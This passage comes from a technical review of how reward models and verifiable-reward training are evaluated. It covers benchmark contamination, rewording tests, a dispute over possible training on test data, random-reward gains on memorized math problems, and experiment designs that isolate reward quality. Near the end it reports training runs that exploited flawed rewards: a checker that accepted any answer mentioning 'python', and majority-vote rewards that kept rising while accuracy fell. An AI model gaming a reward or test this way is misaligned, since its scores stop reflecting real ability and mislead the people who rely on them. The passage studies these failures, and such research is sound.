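The models' RewardBench scores rose slightly after the cleaning, even in reasoning, which had most of the overlap. If the models had been recalling test items, the scores should have fallen. On RewardBench 2, where recall should help much less, the models trained on the original data did slightly better. These differences are small, and the retraining also used early stopping on a validation set, which may have affected the scores.

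The cleaning removed most of the matching training pairs but only a third of the matches on the test side. The remaining overlap doesn't seem to explain the result, because the team got nearly the same scores after training on data with every match removed. A more likely explanation is that the overlap was in the prompts. Llama had written new answers and another reward model had ranked them, so the Skywork models had been trained on the test questions but probably not on the answers they had to compare. The team suspected that many of the removed pairs reflected different preferences from RewardBench's.

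The case is evidence of contamination but not of an inflated score. Similar overlap was common. Liu and colleagues found matches for 800 RewardBench prompts in Preference 700K, another widely used dataset. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) later reported that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench directly or indirectly shared a base model or had very similar training data.

Repeated selection may have been a bigger problem. The Skywork developers filtered their data further and reached 96.8 on RewardBench, but they didn't release that model, partly because they couldn't tell whether the score reflected overfitting. Zhilin Wang estimates in *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* (2025) that only about 95% of RewardBench's labels are correct. If so, a perfect judge would score about 95, and a model that scores 96.8 must agree with some of the wrong labels.

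### New prompts and more wrong answers

*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. The team checked that the prompts didn't overlap with twenty widely used language-model tests. In most domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench.

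Much of this drop is unrelated to recall. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model trained on cleaned data fell from 94.3 to 75.3. If it beat each wrong answer 94.3% of the time and its errors were independent, it would beat all three wrong answers only 83.9% of the time (0.943³), so the format alone could lower the score by about 10 points. Errors on the same prompt are probably correlated, so the real effect is likely smaller.

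The new domains account for much of the rest. The same model scored 37.5 on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", and 76.7 on detecting factual errors, neither of which had an equivalent in RewardBench. The model's score rose from 93.0 to 96.9 in the domain that RewardBench 2 rebuilt from safety, and from 89.9 to 91.7 in the one it rebuilt from harder chat, despite the additional wrong answers. These scores should have fallen if recall had contributed much to the old ones.

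The model scored 98.1 on RewardBench's math and code problems but 67.2 on RewardBench 2's math problems. The cause of this gap is less clear, because the new problems may be harder, and the old ones had a flaw that made them too easy.

### The same items in different words

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found a flaw in RewardBench's math items when they rewrote the benchmark for *reWordBench*. The correct answer always gave its result in a box, and the incorrect one always gave it under an "Answer" heading, so a reward model could have picked the right answer every time without doing any math. When the researchers swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to 73% in one case. That is still well above chance, so the models weren't relying on the format alone, but their original scores had overstated their ability to judge math.

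The format swap was one of 28 transformations, all meant to preserve which answer was better. Some were mild, such as a paraphrase, typos or extra quotation marks. Others were designed to mislead the model, for example by adding the comment "bad" to every line of correct code and "good" to every line of incorrect code. All ten leading reward models in the experiment lost accuracy, in many cases falling below chance.

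The underlying questions stay the same, so harder subject matter can't explain these drops. The drops don't prove that the models had memorized the original wording either, since typos and misleading comments can confuse a model that has never seen an item. Paraphrasing comes closer to testing recall. Wu and colleagues trained their own reward model on HelpSteer2, a small dataset of conversations. On ordinary chat items, it lost 5.0 points under paraphrasing and an average of 15.9 under the other transformations. On safety items, it lost 11.8 points under paraphrasing and an average of 9.1 under the others. The paraphrase results are still ambiguous, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have changed the meaning of some answers.

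The team then trained a second version to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. This version did worse on the original items in all four categories. On ordinary chat, for example, it scored 90.5% on the original items, compared with 93.6% for the first version, but 82.6% on the transformed items, compared with 78.3%. The team also used each version to pick the best of 64 answers from a chatbot. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the second version's picks more often, so a developer who relied on RewardBench would have chosen the less useful reward model.

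### The same answers for different users

RewardBench scores reward models as if one answer were better for everyone. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model changes its ranking when users want different things. Zhou and Li took prompts from public datasets and had seven language models write four answers to each, in styles that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure.

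A language model then wrote a new prompt to suit each answer. In one example, a person drafting legal documents needs a terse definition of armed robbery, while a person running a safety workshop for teenagers needs a long, casual explanation. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, so each of the 1,097 sets has 12 prompts for the same four answers.

Each answer is the best one for a quarter of the prompts. A reward model that always favored the longest answer, or the style of a particular language model, would therefore pick the best answer exactly 25% of the time. Lee and colleagues used a similar safeguard for robots by pairing the same video with different instructions.

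The best of the 24 reward models picked the right answer only 49.3% of the time. In comparisons of two answers, the top score was 70.0%. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning also changed the rankings. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the reward model with the top pairwise score, gave the same ranking of all four answers for all three wordings in 58% of cases. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general-purpose model, was about as accurate when it ranked the answers directly, but its rankings were the same for all three wordings in only 16% of cases.

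These scores measure a different skill than RewardBench scores do, so the fact that they are lower isn't evidence that models had benefited from remembering RewardBench's test items. Some of the errors may also come from debatable labels. Language models wrote the prompts and answers and did most of the quality checks, although people inspected a random 20% of the sets.

### Falling scores and changing rankings

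Someone choosing a reward model needs to know whether the best model on the old test is also the best on the new one. If every model lost 20 points, the choice would stay the same.

Reward models mostly kept the same ranking from RewardBench to RewardBench 2. Scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.97 among 17 reward models trained by the RewardBench 2 team, though the figure is high partly because the team deliberately trained a few of them on reversed preferences. The correlation was weaker for other developers' models, which the team sees as a possible sign that those developers had tuned their models to RewardBench. *Skywork-Reward-V2* lists both scores for eight earlier open reward models. The same four score highest on both tests, but the fourth-place model on RewardBench is first on RewardBench 2, and the second-place model drops to fourth.

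Rewording had a larger effect. Wu and colleagues tested seven conventional reward models, and the most accurate one lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

Four models appear in the published results for both RewardBench 2 and RMGAP. The table shows how often each picked the best of four answers on RMGAP, next to its overall score on RewardBench 2.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RMGAP |
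|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 49.2 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 45.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 42.1 |

Only the top two models swap places, but the first model's lead over the third shrinks from 10.2 points on RewardBench 2 to 1.3 on RMGAP.

That first model also has the highest score in *RewardBench 2*. LMUnit, from Contextual AI, is second with 82.1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is the highest-scoring general-purpose model on the list, with 79.5, but it dates from 2025, so the list is little help in judging the general-purpose models of late 2026.

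The scores predict results better for some uses than for others. RewardBench 2 had a chatbot write 16 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Across 113 reward models, the quality of the chosen answers correlated with the benchmark score at 0.87. For training with PPO, the score mainly helped to rule out bad reward models. The table shows four of the paper's reward models. The first three started from Tulu, an open chatbot that was also the policy in these experiments, and the last started from another chatbot, Llama 8B Instruct.

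| Base model and training data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 answers | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, Tulu data | 78.8 | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu, Skywork data | 88.3 | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu, both datasets | 85.9 | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama, both datasets | 88.9 | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The Llama-based model scores highest on both benchmarks and picks the best answers, but it is the worst of the four for PPO. The policy trained with it barely improved on its starting score of 54.1. Replacing Tulu data with Skywork data raised both benchmark scores by at least 7 points but worsened the results in use. The comparison may favor Tulu data somewhat, because the PPO prompts came from the same collection. Still, the new test was wrong in the same way as the old one, so fresh prompts don't solve this problem. The team advises developers to apply the training recipe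 of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, instead of using the finished reward model.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse chatbots when used in training.

### The dispute over open test data

The second generation of Skywork models, released in July 2025, led to a broader dispute. The strongest version trained on 40 million preference pairs and set records on all seven benchmarks the company reported. It scored 97.8 on RewardBench and raised the record on RM-Bench from 86 to 96. Wang responded with *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025).

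Wang found it implausible that one small model could lead every benchmark by so much, because the benchmarks correlate weakly with one another. The prompts and answers for most of them were public by October 2024. The model's developers had neither released their training pairs nor announced plans to, so outsiders couldn't check the pairs for overlap with the benchmarks. Even with the pairs, a search for shared word sequences might have missed any overlap, since a language model can easily paraphrase a test question.

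Wang devised an indirect check using 154 questions from JudgeBench, a public benchmark for models that judge answers. These questions include an instruction for the answering model to repeat its chosen letter five times, for example "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction and the repeated letters, a change that shouldn't affect which answer is correct. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Skywork reward model | Original | Letters removed | Drop |
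|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, version 2, 40 million pairs | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, version 2, 26 million pairs | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, version 2 | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, version 0.1 | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, version 0.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

All five models did worse without the letters, perhaps because the letters make the final answer easier to find. Only the strongest model's additional drop of about 8 points is therefore suspicious. That model answered 21 fewer questions correctly, compared with 7 to 9 fewer for the others, and lost its lead over the version trained on 26 million pairs. The difference is noticeable, but it comes from one edit to a small test. Wang concludes that the model was overfitted to this part of JudgeBench and that its developers may have trained on benchmark data.

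Wang also noticed that the Llama-based model scored 6.4 points higher on average than the Qwen-based one after training on the same pairs, and suspected that Llama itself might have seen some of the test material. The Qwen-based model scores higher on RMGAP, which is consistent with this. But RMGAP tests a different skill, and the two models' scores fell by similar amounts when Wang removed the letters.

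The Skywork developers don't appear to have replied directly to Wang's test, but their paper contains a partial defense. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people first checked a trusted set of pairs, and a program then looked for new training pairs similar to the ones in that set that the current reward model had misjudged. By this account, the benchmarks didn't guide the selection. However, the process started from the cleaned Skywork data, which still shared word sequences with 460 RewardBench prompts, so the program could have gathered more pairs resembling those prompts. Wang had also objected that the paper didn't test the reward models in use, and a revised version reports strong results from such tests. The work later appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*.

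Whatever happened in this case, Wang is more broadly concerned about incentives. Developers who publish their training data reveal any overlap with a benchmark, while those who keep it private can top the leaderboard without scrutiny. Wang compares this to the economist George Akerlof's market for "lemons", in which buyers can't recognize bad used cars and honest sellers eventually leave.

### Private and refreshed tests

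As a first step, Wang proposes that leaderboards label each model by how much its developers have disclosed. Keeping the test questions secret would be a stronger remedy. Interconnects' *Evaluations*, the post that announced RewardBench, had already mentioned hidden test sets as a way to avoid contamination, but noted that they are expensive because the organizers have to run and maintain everything themselves. Wang's third suggestion, training the same chatbot with every reward model and comparing the results, would cost even more.

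RewardBench 2, reWordBench and RMGAP all use openly described material, and researchers have begun to develop methods on RewardBench 2. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) presents a method that writes instructions for language-model judges, using 100 items from each of five domains for development and the other 1,263 for testing. The split prevents the method from memorizing the test items, but the method could still learn patterns specific to RewardBench 2.

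*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) proposes a test whose items depend on which reward models are being compared, which makes it hard for developers to prepare for. The test searches a large pool of unlabeled prompts for the answers on which two models disagree most, asks a trusted judge which model is right, and combines the results into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula. Only the disputed items need labels. But, as with ensembles, disagreement can't reveal errors that the models share.

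## Random rewards and memorized mathematics problems

A mathematics problem with a known answer doesn't need a reward model. A program can compare a language model's final answer with an answer key and give 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), now underpins most open reasoning models, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026).

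Reliable answer keys are expensive, so researchers have proposed cheaper rewards, such as the model's agreement with its own most common answer. They usually support these proposals with the trained model's score on a public mathematics test. These rewards aren't learned from human judgments, but researchers make the same inference as in the Atari experiments, that the reward must have been good because the policy scored well. The inference fails in the same way if the model has already memorized the test problems.

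Most of the experiments use an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often 16, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has one of −0.58. GRPO then makes the tokens (word fragments) of the correct answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely.

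If every answer gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so the constant reward that kept the Hopper robot upright is useless here. A coin flip is a better null reward because it gives some answers an advantage but is as likely to favor a right answer as a wrong one.

### Coin flips on MATH-500

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, using coin flips and several other poor rewards. The model trained for 300 steps on one set of problems and was tested on another, MATH-500, which contains 500 problems from a dataset published in 2021. It scored 49.4% before training.

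| Reward | What earns 1 point | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | The most common answer, on questions where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Winning a coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

A random reward, which carries no information about mathematics, produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Judged by this score alone, both majority voting and random rewards would look like excellent substitutes for an answer key.

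Llama and OLMo, two model families from other developers, gained little from the random, incorrect and format rewards, and some of these models got worse. Shao and colleagues also tested two methods from other researchers, training on majority votes and training on a single problem. Both worked consistently on Qwen models and often failed on the others.

The gains also shrank on newer questions. On the 2024 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, random rewards raised the Qwen model's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. The 2025 problems appeared after the model's training data ended. On those, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each year's test set has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points and a gain of 4.5 points is little more than one extra problem.

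### Python and prompts

Shao and colleagues suggest that training on bad rewards brought out a useful habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, writing Python code in its answers. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code. In one example, it wrote a program to calculate the distance between two points and then wrote the output, 10.816653826391969, itself. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. After training on random rewards, it used code in up to 95.6% of its answers.

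Making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" had a similar effect without any training, raising accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered a Llama model's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. Code isn't the whole explanation, because the incorrect reward still raised accuracy on MATH-500 when the researchers withheld it from answers that contained code. The format reward no longer raised accuracy under the same restriction.

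The experiment's result also depends on how the researchers prompt the untrained model. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured its accuracy at 50.6% with Qwen's official chat template, the standard text wrapped around a user's question, and 72.2% without the template. Training on random rewards had raised the score to about 70.8% (49.4 + 21.4), slightly below the untrained model's 72.2%. Training on correct rewards raised it to 78.5%, higher than either.

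*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task improved the model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticize several papers on RL for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, for comparing their trained models with baselines that are too low. They argue that if training improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model with better prompting, which requires no additional training.

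A low baseline helps explain the gain from random rewards, but it doesn't explain why an untrained 7-billion-parameter model can solve 72% of MATH-500. The model may be good at this kind of problem or may have already seen these specific problems.

### Finishing the question

Wu and colleagues tested for contamination by giving the model the start of each problem and asking it to continue the text. One MATH-500 problem asks for how many integers n greater than 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly from the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" and then answered it correctly. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a different question, about divisors.

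The researchers counted how often each model reproduced the missing text word for word and how often its continuation contained the right answer. The table shows both results, in percent, when the models saw the first 60% of each problem.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, text completed | Llama 3.1 8B, text completed | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, answer right | Llama 3.1 8B, answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 | 53.6 | 2.4 |
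| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 | 43.4 | 1.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The completions are strong evidence that Qwen's training data included many of these problems. If the model were using mathematical skill to guess how questions end, that skill should also have helped on the 2025 tests, where the completion rate was zero. The model could complete almost none of Minerva Math, although that test is public and older than the model, so a test's age shows only that contamination was possible.

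The answers are weaker evidence. This version of Llama solved only 1.6% of the complete MATH-500 problems under the same conditions, so it was unlikely to solve partial ones. A version of Llama trained to follow instructions answered 15.0% of the partial problems correctly, which suggests that some answers can be guessed from the first 60% of the text.

### Newly generated arithmetic

Contamination doesn't prove that random rewards work by getting the model to recall memorized answers. To test this explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions, to create problems the model couldn't have seen. The program starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes, then repeatedly joins two shorter expressions by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The dataset, RandomCalculation, has 1,000 problems for each length from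 1 to 20 operations.

The answers are often long decimals, so a reward for exact matches would almost always be zero. The team instead used a reward that falls as the error grows. If a is the model's answer and b the right one, the reward is

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

with a tiny constant added to |b| to avoid division by zero. Suppose the right answer is 200. An answer of 200.5 earns about 0.75, an answer of 210 earns 0.475, and an answer of 500 earns nothing.

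The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on the other 300, once with 5-operation problems and once with 10-operation ones. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and, on average, did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random or incorrect rewards, training was unstable, and the small gains on the 5-operation problems gradually disappeared on the 10-operation ones. When the team reversed the reward, performance collapsed.

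Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical ability, explains the gains on MATH-500. Their experiment shows that random rewards can't replace correct ones on RandomCalculation. But besides being newer than MATH-500, RandomCalculation uses a different reward and tests long calculations instead of varied competition problems. If random rewards only strengthen skills that a model already has, they should also fail on calculations that the model does badly.

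There is also some evidence of ordinary skill. Shao and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the numbers in common test problems changed, which it couldn't have done just by recalling the original answers. But when the story around the numbers changed, the model stopped using code. It may have memorized methods for familiar types of problem as well as particular answers.

### The clipping rule

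A coin flip doesn't favor correct answers, so any systematic improvement must come from somewhere else in training. Shao and colleagues suspected GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how far one round of training can change the model, usually to a 20% change in a token's probability. Once a token has become 20% more likely than it was when the model wrote the answer, rewards for that token no longer push its probability up, but penalties can still lower it. The reverse is true once a token has become 20% less likely.

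With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel out on average except at these limits. An example from Wu and colleagues shows why the limits favor what the model already tends to write. A token with a probability of 0.50 reaches its upper limit at 0.60, where only penalties count. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so that limit never applies. It can still fall to its lower limit of 0.68, where only rewards count, so over time training makes it more likely.

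This account fits either explanation of the model's ability. According to Shao and colleagues, the likely tokens are those that begin a Python solution. Wu and colleagues found that the digits of MATH-500 answers already had high probabilities before training, so they think clipping strengthens memorized answers.

When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three different ways, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although some runs improved by chance. In the paper's revised abstract, from February 2026, they give clipping as the main explanation and add that, on Qwen models, random rewards can produce large gains "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

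Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got nearly the opposite result. In their runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is less decisive than the experiment because, with random rewards, the ordinary signal points in random directions and mostly cancels out, while a much smaller push in a constant direction can add up.

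Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit from random rewards and weak ones don't. They measure how much of the useful signal random rewards destroy. If c of the G answers in a group are correct, the average loss is

c × (G − c) / G

In a group of 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The smaller loss helps explain why training is steadier for strong models. But correct rewards would have supplied the same amounts of signal, so on average random rewards don't favor correct answers in either case. The formula therefore doesn't explain why a strong model improves.

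The team's experiments show that the effect isn't limited to Qwen's mathematics models. A Llama model trained on answers from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before training became unstable and its performance collapsed. It also improved with clipping. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that contamination isn't the cause, but they also report that both the original Llama and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500. Their better evidence is that a smaller Qwen mathematics model, which may also be contaminated, gained less, so contamination alone doesn't seem to be enough to explain the gains.

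The basic finding is also disputed. Chen and colleagues cite Oertell and colleagues (2025), who found that random rewards didn't consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Oertell and colleagues attribute the reported gains to details of the algorithms and flaws in the evaluation.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes a switch from reasoning to recall to particular layers of the network. It treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A model could also start solving a question because it had switched to a better method, so some of these questions may not be memorized.

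### Skill without memorization

To separate skill from memorization, researchers need a task that a model is good at but hasn't seen. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, looked for such tasks by measuring pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model gets 2 of 10 attempts right, for example, 5 of those attempts chosen at random will include a correct one 78% of the time. They call a high pass@k "strong model-task alignment".

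Memorized answers also raise pass@k, so the team ran the partial-problem test as well. In the Operation category of KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark, neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama 3.1 8B could complete any problem even when given 80% of its text, yet the team rated both models' alignment with the category as strong.

The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's percentage scores after training with different rewards. BBH and SynLogic are reasoning tests that the team classed as uncontaminated but weakly aligned with the model. The model trained on logic puzzles for the three tests other than MATH-500.

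| Reward | MATH-500 | Operation | BBH | SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8 | 27.2 | 45.2 | 1.5 |
| Correct | 71.0 | 82.4 | 62.7 | 42.6 |
| Majority vote | 69.4 | 56.4 | 33.6 | 2.8 |
| Random | 57.5 | 53.6 | 32.7 | 10.2 |
| Incorrect | 57.0 | 60.8 | 30.3 | 0.0 |
| Format | 55.3 | 37.2 | 44.4 | 1.5 |

On Operation, random rewards produced about half the gain of correct ones, although there was no sign that the model had memorized the problems. Llama's score also rose, from 60.4% to 69.2% with random rewards and to 76.0% with correct ones. These results are the best evidence that random rewards can raise a score without contamination, and they contradict the strongest version of the claim in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. Some of the gain may still come from learning how to present an answer, since the format reward added 10 points for Qwen.

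Alignment doesn't fully predict how random and incorrect rewards affect scores. The team also classed the Counterfactual category as strongly aligned and uncontaminated, and there random rewards raised Qwen's score from 17.2% to 30.8%, but incorrect rewards lowered it to 12.8%. On SynLogic, where alignment is weak, random rewards still added 8.7 points.

The majority-vote results matter more for someone choosing a reward. On BBH, majority voting left the model 11.6 points worse than before training, while correct rewards improved the score by 17.5 points. On SynLogic, majority voting gained 1.3 points, compared with 41.1 for correct rewards. On MATH-500, however, it came within 2 points of correct rewards, so a researcher who tested only on that benchmark could conclude that an answer key is almost unnecessary.

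### Wrong answer keys and format rewards

The incorrect rewards in *Spurious Rewards* also relied on some answers that were labeled wrong but were right. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked a sample of 20 answers labeled wrong and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program failed to recognize a correct answer in a different notation. After a fuller check with GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 and human reviewers, the researchers removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

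Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned-up wrong answers. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct answers, while the gap in the original experiment was 5 points. The deficit was 10.0 points on the AIME competition and 8.5 points on the AMC. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, from a loss of 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

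Even with the mislabeled answers removed, the model trained entirely on wrong answers beat the untrained model when each had a single attempt, though it did no better than a model trained on the format reward. With several attempts per question, it scored up to 6.1 points below the untrained model. It had apparently become more consistent but lost the ability to solve some problems. It also wrote shorter solutions, averaging 932 tokens on AIME problems, compared with 1,343 after training on correct answers.

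The format reward is therefore a useful baseline for an answer key of unknown quality. It can improve a score legitimately, if uninterestingly, because the checking program has to find the final answer and a model that always puts it in a box loses fewer points. But most evidence on how well it works comes from older tests. Shao and colleagues measured a gain of 10.3 points on AIME 2024, but none of the substitutes for correct rewards gained more than 4.5 on AIME 2025. Zhu and Kang included AIME 2025 and AMC 2024, which both appeared after the model, but their main results combine these with earlier years.

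They also trained on random answer keys, such as a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. This doesn't refute the coin-flip result, because a coin flip rewards half of all answers, right or wrong, while a random key rewards almost none, and most of those are wrong. The learning rate was also ten times as high as in Chen and colleagues' replication of the coin-flip experiment, which may have made the drop larger.

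The experiment on real errors is more relevant to practice. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. They trained five models, ranging from 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions. For all five, training on the corrected data raised scores by 5.7 to 12.1 points on a test set with corrected answers. The largest of these models is far bigger than any in the coin-flip experiments.

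### Cheap rewards on clean tests

Gupta and Joshi, whose review covers work up to September 2026, consider the cause of the random-reward gains an open question. The competing studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so their results aren't directly comparable. But Gupta and Joshi think the studies agree that a test older than the model can make any reward look useful.

Results on AIME 2025, RandomCalculation and the uncontaminated reasoning tests support the claim that correct rewards teach a model something, but not the claim that random rewards are nearly as good. The second claim has some support on Operation, but even there random rewards produced only half the gain of correct ones. Majority voting also seems to be a much weaker substitute for correct rewards than its MATH-500 scores suggest. Gupta and Joshi describe one longer training run in which the accuracy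 of majority-vote rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the rewards themselves kept rising.

There is better support for the more modest claim that RLVR can tolerate some random errors in an otherwise correct reward. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. That test is contaminated for this model, but Egashira and colleagues (2026) also found that random errors mostly just slowed learning on generated arithmetic problems.

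Errors that a model can exploit were far more harmful on the same generated problems. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. Shao and colleagues had rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B only for using that word, and its MATH-500 score went up. The experiments differ in other ways, but a reward for mentioning Python is clearly not a good reward for mathematics.

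Switching to a newer Qwen model doesn't remove the contamination. Wu and colleagues gave untuned Qwen3 models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The 4-billion-parameter model completed 21.8% of the problems, the 8-billion model 32.0% and the 14-billion model 43.6%. None of the three completed any AIME 2025 problems. The conversation-tuned 14-billion model completed only 7.4% of MATH-500, but this may be because it tends to answer a partial question instead of continuing it, not because it no longer has the problems memorized. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

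## Designing a test that isolates reward quality

To separate the effect of a learned reward from that of the levels, researchers can freeze the reward and train new policies with either the learned or the ground-truth reward, on either fixed or freshly generated levels. They can then score the policies from all four conditions using the ground-truth reward.

### Two rewards on two sets of levels

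The table uses invented numbers for the average scores.

| New policy trained on | Fixed levels | Fresh levels |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth reward | 10 | 8 |
| Learned reward | 9 | 3 |
| Shortfall | 1 | 5 |

Using the learned reward lowers the agent's score by only 1 point on the fixed levels but by 5 points on fresh levels, so testing only on the fixed levels misses 4 points of the shortfall.

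The ground-truth agents lost 2 points on fresh levels, perhaps because those levels are harder. Without the ground-truth row, a researcher might blame the learned reward for the other agents' entire drop from 9 to 3. If the ground-truth agents had scored 4 on fresh levels and the learned-reward agents 3, the shortfall would still be 1, and the reward would explain almost none of the drop.

This comparison requires the reward to come from the fixed levels alone. The policies in the fresh column then train on newly generated levels and are tested on others that no policy has seen. A third row could give the scores with a null reward as a baseline.

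Each number should be an average over several learned rewards and several policies, because the 4-point result combines the errors of all four averages. If each average has a standard error of 0.5, the result has a standard error of 1 (the square root of 4 × 0.25).

Part of the shortfall can still come from failures of the training algorithm, because a correct reward may be hard to optimize on varied levels. Scoring both policies by the learned reward, as Tien and colleagues did, can detect such failures.

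Gleave and colleagues ran a similar experiment in a simulated maze, but moved a wall instead of using fresh levels. Policies trained on the true reward scored −5.2 in the original maze and −6.6 with the wall moved. Policies trained on a reward learned from comparisons scored −5.6 and −5.0, so the learned reward passed the test. Its higher score in the second maze may mean that it was easier to learn from than the true reward, or may be noise.

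The policy trained alongside a reward learned with AIRL scored a respectable −5.4, but new policies trained on the frozen reward scored −27.3 in the same maze and −22.7 with the wall moved. The reward was therefore inadequate even in the original maze, which the usual measure, the score of the policy trained alongside it, did not reveal.

Testing on one changed level isn't enough, however. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) gives the example of a robot whose user cares equally about short and smooth routes. Two estimates of the user's preferences weight these 40 to 60 and 60 to 40. For one destination, the first estimate's route falls 0.08 short of the best possible score and the second's falls 0.52 short. For another destination, the shortfalls are 0.17 and zero, so the ranking reverses.

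Wilde and Alonso-Mora compared randomly chosen preferences on three simulated robot problems. The average correlation between scores on a training task and on a test task was 0.44 for navigation, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks. They suggest testing on several tasks, possibly chosen to be difficult.

### Comparing rewards with EPIC

Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), compares the numbers that two reward functions give to the same transitions, without using the training algorithm. A transition consists of a situation, an action and the next situation.

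Comparing raw reward values would be misleading because different reward functions can have the same best policy. EPIC ignores differences that come from multiplying every reward by a positive number, adding a constant to every reward, or adding a shaping term like the one in AIRL.

The calculation has two steps. The first removes shaping by correcting each reward with averages over randomly drawn situations S and S′ and actions A:

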